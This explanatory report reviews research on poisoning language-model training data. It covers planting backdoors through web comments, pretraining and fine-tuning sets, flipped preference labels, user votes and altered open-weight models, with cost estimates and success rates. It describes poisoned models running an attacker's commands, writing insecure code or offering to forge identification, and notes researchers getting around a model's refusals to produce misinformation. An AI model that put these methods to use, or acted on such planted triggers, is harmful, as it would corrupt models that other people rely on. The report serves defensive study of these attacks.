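Graf and colleagues also applied HALFLIFE to advertising and found that this route does not work, although it looks easier because an advertiser can pay an exchange to place text on thousands of sites. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's saved pages and found no text advertisements. Of these slots, 92.9 percent contained only an empty placeholder, because the advertisement loads when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves the page without running them.

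Some crawlers run the scripts, so the researchers revisited 10,000 pages with one that did. Most slots then filled, but 75.9 percent of them held a frame from another website, and a frame's contents are not part of the page's own text. Another 5.6 percent did contain text on the page, but advertisers wrote none of it. About two thirds was Google's suggested topics, and the rest was stray program code.

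The low price of an advertisement is irrelevant because its probability of inclusion is near zero. This result applies only to advertisements that networks place automatically, not to sponsored articles and other paid content that a site's owner approves. Such content may well survive extraction but would be hard to place on thousands of sites.

### Which poisons survive rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison and tested this step on pages that had passed the filters. They used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

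| Planted text | What had to survive | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |
| Harmful answer with a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repetition of earlier text after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |

The harmful answers survived paraphrasing in 70 percent of cases, but a backdoor also needs its trigger, a meaningless string that the paraphrasing model usually dropped. Paraphrasing preserved ordinary opinions well because it is supposed to keep the meaning.

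The figure of 6,300 comments assumes that an attacker needs 250 documents, a number that comes from a gibberish backdoor. If a developer trained only on rewritten text, an attacker would have to post about 530,000 gibberish comments for 250 to survive the rewriting. For brand claims, the attacker would need only about 9,700 comments, but nobody has shown that 250 brand claims have any effect.

### Short comments and long documents

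The 6,300 figure is also based on counting a comment of about 50 tokens as equal to a document of about 1,700. Matching the total amount of text would take around 8,400 surviving comments, which means posting about 210,000. The number needed could be between these two estimates or outside that range, because Graf and colleagues did not test how many comments it takes to plant a backdoor. An attacker could write longer comments at almost no expense, but the survival rates come from short ones.

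In their brand experiments, they did test whether short texts can shift a model's preferences. They promoted Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they mixed 40 questions and answers, repeated as often as necessary, into the training data of models of five sizes. They counted a model as favouring the attacker's brand if it gave a higher probability to a statement praising that brand than to the same statement with the names swapped.

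The table shows the difference in percentage points from a clean model of the same size, first before fine-tuning and then after. The poison rates are shares of training tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% poisoned | 0.01% poisoned | 0.1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0, then +1.8 | +9.5, then +5.5 | +18.6, then +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7, then +3.1 | +16.0, then +5.3 | +20.1, then +5.6 |
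| 260 million | +6.5, then +4.2 | +15.1, then +2.9 | +19.6, then +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1, then +1.5 | +17.6, then +2.7 | +20.7, then +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2, then +2.3 | +18.7, then +3.3 | +19.0, then +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the effect seems to follow the number of planted texts more closely than their share of the data. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share gives a larger model far more planted texts. At 0.01 percent, the smallest model trained on about 5,200 planted texts and shifted by 9.5 points. At 0.001 percent, the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 5,700 and shifted by 11.1 points. With about ten times as many planted texts, the two models shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points, respectively. These comparisons are not conclusive, because larger models may learn more from each planted text. But if the pattern holds, developers cannot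 make the attack much more expensive by adding clean data.

After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the shift at the highest poison rate, and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the remaining effect was between 2.3 and 3.3 points whether the attacker had planted about 10,000 texts or a million. The researchers used only 20 test questions for each pair of brands, so differences this small could be noise.

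The effect also depended on the format of the text. Most of these models were trained on exchanges labelled "User" and "Assistant", which a developer could easily filter out. Unlabelled questions and answers, which look most like real comments, worked about as well before fine-tuning, but afterwards they had no visible effect on the two largest models, with shifts of +0.1 and −0.3 points. The format hardest to filter out therefore had the least lasting effect on the models most like commercial ones, though even those two models were tiny by commercial standards.

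### Turning comments into dollars

Graf and colleagues argue that automation makes it feasible to post enough comments, but they give no price. The table below uses two invented prices, one cent and ten cents for each comment that appears on a page, to show how much the total cost depends on the attacker's goal.

| Goal | Comments posted | At 1 cent | At 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 surviving comments of any kind | 6,300 | $63 | $630 |
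| A shift of about 10 points in a small model before fine-tuning | 130,000 | $1,300 | $13,000 |
| As much surviving text as in the 250 documents | 210,000 | $2,100 | $21,000 |
| 250 surviving gibberish comments after rewriting | 530,000 | $5,300 | $53,000 |

A realistic cost estimate should include buying accounts, getting around spam filters and posting comments that moderators delete before a crawler arrives. Sites that allow anonymous comments are cheap to post on, but they also attract ordinary spammers, so their owners have the most reason to remove spam.

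Developers could raise the cost of an attack with comment-aware text extraction, which treats visitors' comments differently from the main text of a page. Graf and colleagues suggest either removing comments before other processing or filtering them more strictly than the main text. WordPress runs most of the pages with comments, so software that recognised its layout could cover much of the web. Removing comments would also discard corrections, advice and answers to questions that appear nowhere else on the page. Developers would lose less data if they compared successive crawls of the same page and set aside only recent comments, which would give moderators time to remove the bad ones.

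## How many poisoned documents a language model needs, and what they cost to write

The comment estimate uses the 250-document requirement from Souly and colleagues, who found in 2025 that the number stayed about the same however much clean data they added. A medical study from the same year gives the requirement as a share of training tokens, 0.001 percent. The cost of poisoning rises with the amount of training data only under the second rule. Each rule is better supported for some goals than for others.

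### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues, most of them from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They normally used 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for balancing model size against data, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set. Each document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

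Bigger models are usually trained on more clean data, so the researchers also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount to separate the effect of model size from that of clean data. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

The measure of success was perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. If the trigger raises the perplexity of a model's output by 50, the damage is already easy to see. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed at every size when only 100 were used.

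The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The largest model was not far harder to poison, so this share did not decide the outcome. In Anthropic's published charts, the backdoor starts to appear after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, and after 150 to 250 in the smallest. The researchers did not test any number of documents between 100 and 250, so an attacker might need somewhat fewer than 250.

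The number of poisoned examples needed doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, but it does depend on the goal. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They started from three points in its original training, the last after four times as much clean data as the first. From each point, the backdoor worked well after four batches of 1,024 examples, all of them poisoned. That is about 4,100 examples, sixteen times the number in the gibberish test. Part of the difference arises because the models learned less from each poisoned example when a batch contained many of them.

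Fine-tuning required far fewer poisoned examples. The researchers planted the same language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to push the backdoor's success rate above 80 percent. Based on the curve they fitted to these results, a hundredfold larger dataset raises the number needed by only about 17 percent. The learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model and which an outside attacker cannot see, mattered much more. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

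### Five dollars of vaccine misinformation

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied an attack without a trigger. The researchers added false medical articles to the Pile and trained models on the result, so that anyone who asked about the subject might get a harmful answer. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the study's findings that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8 percent, and that generating the 2,000 articles cost five dollars. The corrupted models matched clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

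The 4.8 percent could be a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. According to *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a news report on the study, slightly more than 7 percent of answers were harmful at this dose. A relative increase of 4.8 percent would then mean about one extra harmful answer in 300, while a rise of 4.8 points would mean about one extra in 20.

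At five dollars for 2,000 articles, each article costs a quarter of a cent. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* gives a second figure of less than 100 dollars for 50,000 articles averaging 600 tokens, or less than a fifth of a cent each. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was inexpensive even then, and had to get around its refusals to write such material. Neither figure includes the researchers' time.

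The same news report quotes their estimate of under 100 dollars for LLaMA 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. Poisoning 0.001 percent of that training set takes 20 million tokens. At about 500 tokens per article, as in the vaccine test, that is 40,000 articles. They would cost 100 dollars at a quarter of a cent each, or 80 dollars at a fifth of a cent each, which agrees with the estimate.

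The LLaMA 2 figure is an extrapolation, since the largest model described in the supplement has 4 billion parameters and trained on 104.7 billion tokens. It assumes that the same share of poison would have the same effect on a model about 17 times as large, trained on 19 times as much data. The vaccine result does not establish this, because it comes from a single corpus size, with 2,000 articles in 100 billion tokens. A test at one size cannot show whether the effect depends on the poison's share of the data or on the number of poisoned articles.

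### The bill for 15 trillion tokens

The two rules differ most for the largest training sets. The table shows costs for three corpus sizes at the price of the vaccine articles, about five dollars per million tokens.

| Training corpus | Articles at 0.001% of tokens | Cost at a fixed share | Cost of a fixed 2,000 articles | Cost of Souly's 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 2,000 | $5 | $5 | $2.10 |
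| 2 trillion tokens | 40,000 | $100 | $5 | $2.10 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 300,000 | $750 | $5 | $2.10 |

The last column is an upper limit, because a short program can produce random tokens for nothing.

Most of the expense is in placing text, so the number of documents matters more than the cost of writing them. If about 4 percent of planted texts reach the training data, as in the comment simulation, then 300,000 surviving articles require 7.5 million attempts. Writing a different article for each attempt would cost about 19,000 dollars. At an invented price of one cent per placement, posting them would cost another 75,000 dollars, compared with 63 dollars to get 250 documents through. These totals are rough, because articles may survive filtering at a different rate from comments. Even so, an attack that is cheap under one of the two rules can need a budget and an organisation under the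 other.

### Triggers, beliefs and general damage

The evidence for a fixed count is strongest for backdoors with a trigger. It includes the experiments of Souly and colleagues and *SilentCall* (2026), which describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a 4-billion-parameter model secretly call an outside tool whenever the trigger appeared. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half of the training set, and success became common from about 1,000. As in the gibberish test, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training set, but the hidden tool call was a harder behaviour and needed more than ten times as many examples as the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

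Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned models on small poisoned sets that failed to create a backdoor. When they added clean examples of the same task in the same format, the same poisoned examples produced a reliable one. Their explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples cannot learn which feature of the input goes with the bad behaviour. The clean examples share every feature except the trigger, so the model can learn to link the behaviour to the trigger.

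A false belief differs from a backdoor because clean data contradicts it. Ordinary text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so adding more of it does not train the model against the backdoor. But ordinary text does contain true statements about vaccines, and a corpus ten times as large will have roughly ten times as many. If this reasoning is right, poisoned documents must make up a fixed share of the text about a subject, and a lie about an obscure drug should be cheaper to plant than one about vaccines. None of these studies tests that prediction.

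The direct evidence on beliefs is mixed. In Graf and colleagues' brand experiments, the model's preferences before fine-tuning seemed to follow the number of planted texts. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports the opposite for a fine-tuning attack, measured by how often the model mentioned particular things. Doubling the training set from 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples to 4,000 and 6,000 made the attack no more effective. Both sets were 40 percent poison, however, so the result may not apply at 0.001 percent.

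Repeating a false claim in more documents also seems to help only up to a point. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents asserting 40 false facts. The model's belief rate was 8 percent with one document per fact, 28 percent with 100, and 32 percent with 500. At a quarter of a cent each, the first 100 documents cost 25 cents per fact, while the next 400 cost a dollar and added only four percentage points. The training set contained only these documents, so no other text diluted them.

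Even a false claim that a model repeats may not affect what it does. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained eight models of up to 48 billion parameters on false statements about capital cities, using 1,000 statements per country. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 percent of cases. In another test, a simple program picked the capital from eight cards using only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

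Their second test suggests that a story is easier to plant than a fact that someone must reason with. They used Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019 and 2020 bushfires, when police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. After training on 100 passages from these posts, the models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. The 100 passages made up 1.76 percent of the training tokens, more than a thousand times the share in the vaccine study. It is therefore easier for an attacker to get a slogan repeated than to change the decisions that people or programs base on a model's answers.

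For an attacker who simply wants to make a model worse at everything, the evidence favours a fixed share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction of the training tokens at random and measured the effect on clean text. They found that the damage approximately follows

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poison rate by token, and C and a are constants fitted to a given model at a given stage of training. If the corpus grows tenfold and the attacker plants no more tokens than before, the damage shrinks by a factor of 10^a. The attacker can offset this only by planting ten times as much.

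Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent a would generally equal 2 if the training process responded smoothly to small amounts of poison, and the damage would then shrink a hundredfold. Their experiments gave non-integer exponents, which they attribute to rare but informative examples in the data. Both constants also rose with model size, so a larger model may suffer more from the same share of poison. Their poison rates were higher than those in backdoor studies, so the formula may not hold at 0.001 percent.

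### What survives later training

Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that produces gibberish partly because they could test for it immediately after pretraining. Many backdoors that would be more useful to an attacker, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, can only be measured after fine-tuning, and Anthropic acknowledges that earlier researchers had found such behaviours harder to plant. The 250-document figure therefore applies to an easy goal, and it was measured before fine-tuning, the stage most likely to remove the backdoor.

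Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether four kinds of poisoning survive clean fine-tuning and preference training. They pre-trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 percent of the tokens poisoned. A backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived, and some models responded with gibberish to every triggered prompt. It persisted even when only 0.001 percent of the tokens were poisoned. At 0.1 percent, a backdoor that made models repeat confidential instructions also survived, as did false beliefs about products and facts. A backdoor meant to switch off the models' refusals did not survive.

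This weakens the 750-dollar estimate, because Alber and colleagues tested for harm by having their models continue short medical phrases, which requires no fine-tuning. If poisoned documents must make up 0.1 percent of the training data for a false belief to survive later training, writing enough of them for a 15-trillion-token dataset would cost 75,000 dollars. The cost might be lower, because 0.1 percent worked and a smaller share might too.

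In a small test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 50 to 100 German questions with English answers, which greatly weakened the language switch. A similar treatment of Pythia nearly eliminated it. But the test was unusually favourable to the developer, because the clean examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose examples that way. Less targeted training sometimes works too. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that researchers had planted in the fine-tuning stage before it.

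Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test so far, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to make an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, download and run an attacker's program when it encountered a trigger. They poisoned 0.1 percent of a 100-billion-token corpus and trained models of three sizes on it. They then gave the models three stages of clean training, using example answers, preference pairs, and automatically scored command-line tasks. The table gives the share of prompts on which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

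| Model size (parameters) | Trigger: an ordinary file path | Trigger: a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The file paths contained the name of a particular company, so the target's own computer would supply the trigger. Counting an attack as successful if it works once in 32 attempts favours the attacker, but is reasonable for an agent that meets the same trigger many times. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. The attack success rates come from planted documents that stated the rule in plain prose. Sample conversations showing the behaviour worked far less well, with a success rate of 3.2 percent for the file path in the largest model and zero for the rare string.

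At a dose of 0.1 percent, the attacker plants about 500,000 short documents, far more than the 250 used by Souly and colleagues. They contain 100 million tokens and would cost 500 dollars at the price of the vaccine articles. When Hu and colleagues cut the rare-string attack to 2,500 documents, the command appeared on only 1.4 percent of prompts. Those documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250. A similar amount of text thus produced a dependable gibberish backdoor in one study and a barely detectable backdoor in the other, where the model had to learn a harder behaviour and retain it through further training. The low-dose result comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison produced the command slightly less often, on 0.8 percent of prompts.

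Hu and colleagues used the same corpus size for every model, so they cannot tell whether their attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the corpus. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, an attacker would need about half a million documents if the number matters, or about 75 million (0.1 percent of the tokens) if the share does.

### Beyond 13 billion parameters

Nobody has published a test of the 250-document result on a pretraining run larger than the original. The pretraining experiments of 2026 were smaller, with at most 4 billion parameters for Hu and colleagues and 1.3 billion for Graf and colleagues. Souly and colleagues tested corpora from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a 43-fold range. Applying their result to a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 58 times as large as their biggest, means extrapolating over a wider range than they tested.

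Results from smaller studies conflict on whether larger models are more resistant to poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor after clean training, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned fine-tuning examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But in Graf and colleagues' brand experiments, larger models lost more of the planted preference during fine-tuning. The attack goals differed, and Graf and colleagues gave larger models more training text while Hu and colleagues did not. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

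The best results from each study (250 documents, a malicious command and a 92.7 percent success rate) don't show that one cheap attack on a commercial model could achieve all three. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, deliberately avoids assuming that success rates carry over from one experiment to another, and the 1.4 percent result at 2,500 documents supports that caution. These experiments also left out some steps of commercial training. Many developers now add a phase of higher-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how that phase would affect a backdoor.

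## Corrupting fine-tuning sets and human preference labels

An attacker needs fewer poisoned items after pretraining than during it. Souly and colleagues needed thousands of examples to plant their language switch during pretraining, but only dozens during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and there is less training on clean data afterwards that could weaken the planted behaviour.

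These datasets are harder to reach, however, because a comment on a blog will not end up in them. The attacker must contribute examples, work as an annotator, give feedback that the developer trains on, or publish an altered model for others to download. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues note in *Pick Your Poison* (2026) that developers routinely fine-tune on public instruction sets, crowd workers' answers and conversations with users. Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that both poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can make a coding agent run an attacker's commands.

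### Choosing which examples to poison

Most tests of fine-tuning backdoors pick the poisoned examples at random. Muhamed and colleagues found that random selection can badly underestimate the danger. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on clean questions and answers plus a few poisoned ones. They kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and the attack's success rate ranged from 3 to 80 percent depending on which poisoned examples they chose.

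An attacker has to choose examples for their combined effect, because they interact. In one task, a date in the prompt was supposed to make the model refuse harmless requests. A set built by repeatedly adding whichever example helped most had no effect with two examples, but succeeded 33 percent of the time with three and 76 percent with four. The four examples that worked best individually reached only 49 percent together, and four copies of the best one had no effect.

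The only sure way to measure a set's success is to fine-tune a model on it, and 900 candidates give about 10²¹ possible sets of nine, too many to test. Muhamed and colleagues therefore trained a small model to predict a set's success from its text. They used it to score hundreds of thousands of sets and tested only the most promising. The table shows the results of small-scale experiments limited to 1,500 trial runs per task.

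| Task for the backdoor | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Average random set | Best of 1,500 random sets | Set found with the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmless requests | 4 | 200 | 4% | 39% | 72% |
| Output a destructive command | 5 | 100 | 39% | 76% | 92% |
| Agree to harmful requests | 2 | 100 | 28% | 52% | 67% |

Each trial took about three minutes on one H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip, so 1,500 trials take about 75 GPU-hours. The researchers estimated that their searches cost roughly 75 to 150 dollars in cloud computing, which is one to two dollars per GPU-hour for 1,500 trials. At three dollars per GPU-hour, an attacker would spend about 225 dollars.

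Searching carefully for examples to plant is a fixed cost that reduces how many an attacker needs. If a search costing 75 to 150 dollars lets an attacker plant four examples instead of 40, it pays for itself when each of the 36 examples saved would have cost more than about two to four dollars to place. The search would be wasted on someone who can upload examples freely, but it might be worthwhile for a contractor who writes only a few answers for a developer.

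The attacker can also do most of the search on a small imitation of the victim's training run. Muhamed and colleagues used a predictor trained on the small experiments to choose sets of five to nine examples for larger experiments with 900 to 1,000 clean examples. They needed about ten full-size trials per task, at 40 minutes each, or roughly seven additional GPU-hours. The chosen sets succeeded 80, 69 and 58 percent of the time on the three tasks, while random sets averaged 20, 29 and 34 percent.

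The imitation has to be reasonably accurate, though. When tested on nine other models, the sets chosen for LLaMA-3-8B beat the best of ten random sets on six of the nine for the two tasks involving refusal or compliance, and on only four for the destructive command. An attacker who guesses the wrong model may therefore gain little from the search.

Such small sets of poisoned examples can also fail when there is more clean data. Doubling the clean data reduced the success rate to zero when the model processed all the data at every step, though individual runs still reached up to 71 percent with the small random batches that developers normally use. This seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that a hundredfold larger fine-tuning set barely changes the number of poisoned examples needed. The results probably differ because Muhamed and colleagues deliberately used the smallest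 number of examples that had a noticeable effect, which left no margin.

The researchers also attacked Kimi-K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, through a commercial fine-tuning service. Two poisoned examples, chosen through a search of 200 trials and mixed with 200 clean ones, produced the unwanted refusals 72 percent of the time. Random pairs produced them 16 percent of the time on average. The model's size offered no obvious protection, though 200 clean examples is a tiny fine-tuning set. The researchers did not test their sets against defences that look for poisoned data. They also did not try to make the examples inconspicuous, so someone reading the 200 answers might well notice a refusal to describe the Earth.

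### How preference labels train a model

Developers use the annotators' choices between pairs of answers to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The standard assumption is that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer the first answer:

probability of preferring answer y to answer z = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Here r is the reward model's score. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer's chance is 73 percent if the gap is one point and 88 percent if it is two. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' labels as closely as possible. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut,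 trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and in theory leads to the same result.

When an annotator lies about which answer is better, the reward model generalises from the false label to similar answers. The language model then learns to produce whatever answers the reward model now scores highly.

### The fewest labels an attacker must flip

Kusaka and colleagues, in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, calculate the minimum number of preference labels an attacker must flip to get the reward model they want. The attacker can change which answer is marked as preferred, but not the prompts or the answers themselves. The paper measures cost as the number of flipped labels.

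A toy example shows where the savings come from. Suppose a reward model scores answers only by their length. Annotators have compared six pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer, and usually preferred the shorter one. An attacker wants the model to score longer answers higher.

| Pair | Difference in length (hundreds of words) | Honest choice | Naive attack | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
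| 1 | 1 | Shorter | Longer | Shorter |
| 2 | 1 | Shorter | Longer | Shorter |
| 3 | 1 | Shorter | Longer | Shorter |
| 4 | 1 | Shorter | Longer | Shorter |
| 5 | 4 | Shorter | Shorter | Longer |
| 6 | 2 | Longer | Longer | Longer |
| Labels flipped | | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum of differences where the longer answer won | | 2 | 6 | 6 |

For a given set of pairs, the labels affect the trained reward model only through the sum in the last row. Both attacks raise that sum from 2 to 6, so they produce the same model. Each extra hundred words lowers an answer's score by about 0.68 with the honest labels and raises it by about 0.17 after either attack. The model's estimate of how often people prefer an answer that is a hundred words longer rises from 34 to 54 percent. The naive attacker flips four labels, while the better-informed one flips only the label on the most lopsided pair.

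A real reward model describes each answer with thousands of numbers, called features, and there is one such sum for each feature. The attacker can use any set of labels that gives the right value for all of them. Kusaka and colleagues write the problem as

minimise ‖ζ‖ subject to Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O) and −θ_O ≤ ζ ≤ 1 − θ_O

The vector θ_O lists, for each pair of answers, the probability that an honest annotator prefers the first, and θ_A lists the probabilities under a naive attack that already works. The unknown ζ is the change the attacker makes to the honest probabilities, and ‖ζ‖ is its total size. The matrix Φ holds the difference in features between the two answers in each pair. The equation ensures that the new labels produce the same reward model as the naive attack, and the inequalities keep every probability between 0 and 1. A computer can solve this kind of problem quickly even for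 large datasets.

The researchers also prove bounds on the minimum cost. They are based on the part of the naive change that affects the reward model at all:

v = Φ†Φ(θ_A − θ_O)

where Φ† is the pseudo-inverse of Φ, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix. If the cost is the number of flips, the attacker must pay at least the sum of the squared entries of v divided by its largest entry, ignoring signs. In the toy example, v is one sixth of each difference in length. Its squares add up to 2/3 and its largest entry is also 2/3, so the minimum is one flip, which the cheapest attack achieves.

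The minimum number of flips is never more than the naive attack uses. It is also no more than the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, provided that adding v to the honest probabilities keeps them all between 0 and 1. In the toy example, adding v would raise the last pair's probability to 4/3, so only the naive attack's bound of four flips applies.

The savings depend on the ratio of comparisons to features. When there are fewer comparisons than features, usually only one set of labels produces the reward model the attacker wants, so the naive attack is already the cheapest. When there are many more comparisons than features, many different sets of labels produce the same reward model, and the attacker can choose a cheaper one. In simulations, savings appeared once comparisons outnumbered features by about five to one.

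Kusaka and colleagues then tested the method on three public preference datasets. They started with an existing attack that flips 5 percent of the labels to make a model's answers longer, and used the method to reduce the number of flips as far as they could. It did not reduce the number on the smallest dataset, which had fewer comparisons than features. The table gives the results for the other two.

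| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Labels flipped by the naive attack | Fewer flips with the cheaper attack | Increase in length, naive | Increase in length, cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 3,695 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 3,695 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 3,695 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 8,040 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
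| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 8,040 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 8,040 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

These savings are far smaller than in the toy example, and some came with a weaker attack. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the attacker flipped 30 percent fewer labels but achieved only half the increase in length. The theory predicts an identical result, but it assumes the features stay fixed, and here the researchers trained the whole model. The drops for the two Llama models on the same dataset could be noise, because the results varied widely between runs.

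The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows every label and feature and can flip any label. A real annotator sees only the pairs in their own queue, so a real attacker would probably have to flip more labels than the minimum. The minimum is therefore most useful to a developer, who can use it to work out how much damage an untrusted annotator could do with a given number of labels.

### Joining the annotators or voting as a user

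The monetary cost of flipping labels depends on the price of each dishonest label. An attacker who bribes annotators has to pay that price, but one who works as an annotator is paid for every label, honest or not, and mainly spends time. To flip 5 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, an infiltrator would have to label at least 8,040 comparisons. If each took two minutes, a rate assumed here for illustration, the work would take 268 hours, or almost seven full-time weeks.

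Someone who gives the wrong answer every time is easy to catch, though. An infiltrator who lies on only one comparison in ten would have to label 80,400 comparisons, half the dataset, to make the same number of flips. One person could not label that many, so the attacker would need accomplices.

Repeated labelling also raises the number of dishonest labels an attacker needs. Suppose that three randomly assigned annotators judge each pair, the majority decides, and honest annotators always agree. An attacker must then control about 13.5 percent of the individual judgments to corrupt 5 percent of the final labels. For HH-RLHF, that is about 65,000 judgments, compared with 8,040 when one annotator judges each pair. Tripling the developer's labelling cost therefore multiplies the number of dishonest labels needed by about eight.

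Poisoning 5 percent of the data was also enough in an attack with a more harmful aim, though 5 percent is not a universal threshold. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) gives examples from a 13-billion-parameter model trained with 5 percent of its feedback poisoned. In one, a user asked for an identification card with false information, and the model offered to create it. This attack needs more access than flipping labels, because the backdoor's trigger has to appear in some of the prompts that annotators judge.

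Chatbot users can influence training without being hired if the developer trains on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user could change a model for everyone this way. Because a chatbot's answers vary at random, the user can prompt it so that it sometimes produces the desired falsehood, then upvote those answers and downvote the others. Training on these votes makes the model more likely to repeat the falsehood to other people. The researchers used this method to plant invented facts and false financial news, and to make a model write less secure code.

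Each vote takes only a few seconds, so the unit cost is close to zero. The inclusion probability is hard to estimate because the user cannot see whether the developer trains on votes, how many it discards, or how it weighs one person's votes against everyone else's. A popular service may collect so many votes that one person's have no effect, although a falsehood about an obscure subject would face few opposing votes. An attacker who needs thousands of votes may also need many accounts, which have a market price.

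### Altering a published model

An attacker can avoid the problem of access by doing all the fine-tuning themselves. Many developers publish their models' weights (parameters), and anyone can download such an open-weight model, train it further and publish the result. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear downloaded and trained one in about an hour for under 100 dollars. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies her as a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for Semgrep, which makes software for finding flaws in code.

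Paxton-Fear described the work in a post on X, and *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) gives a fuller account. She first trained a model to change its coding style, and it kept the new style even when she told it to go back. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands on the user's computer. The model regularly produced the flaw, including for new requests and in subject areas the examples had not covered. She also found that larger models were easier to change than small ones.

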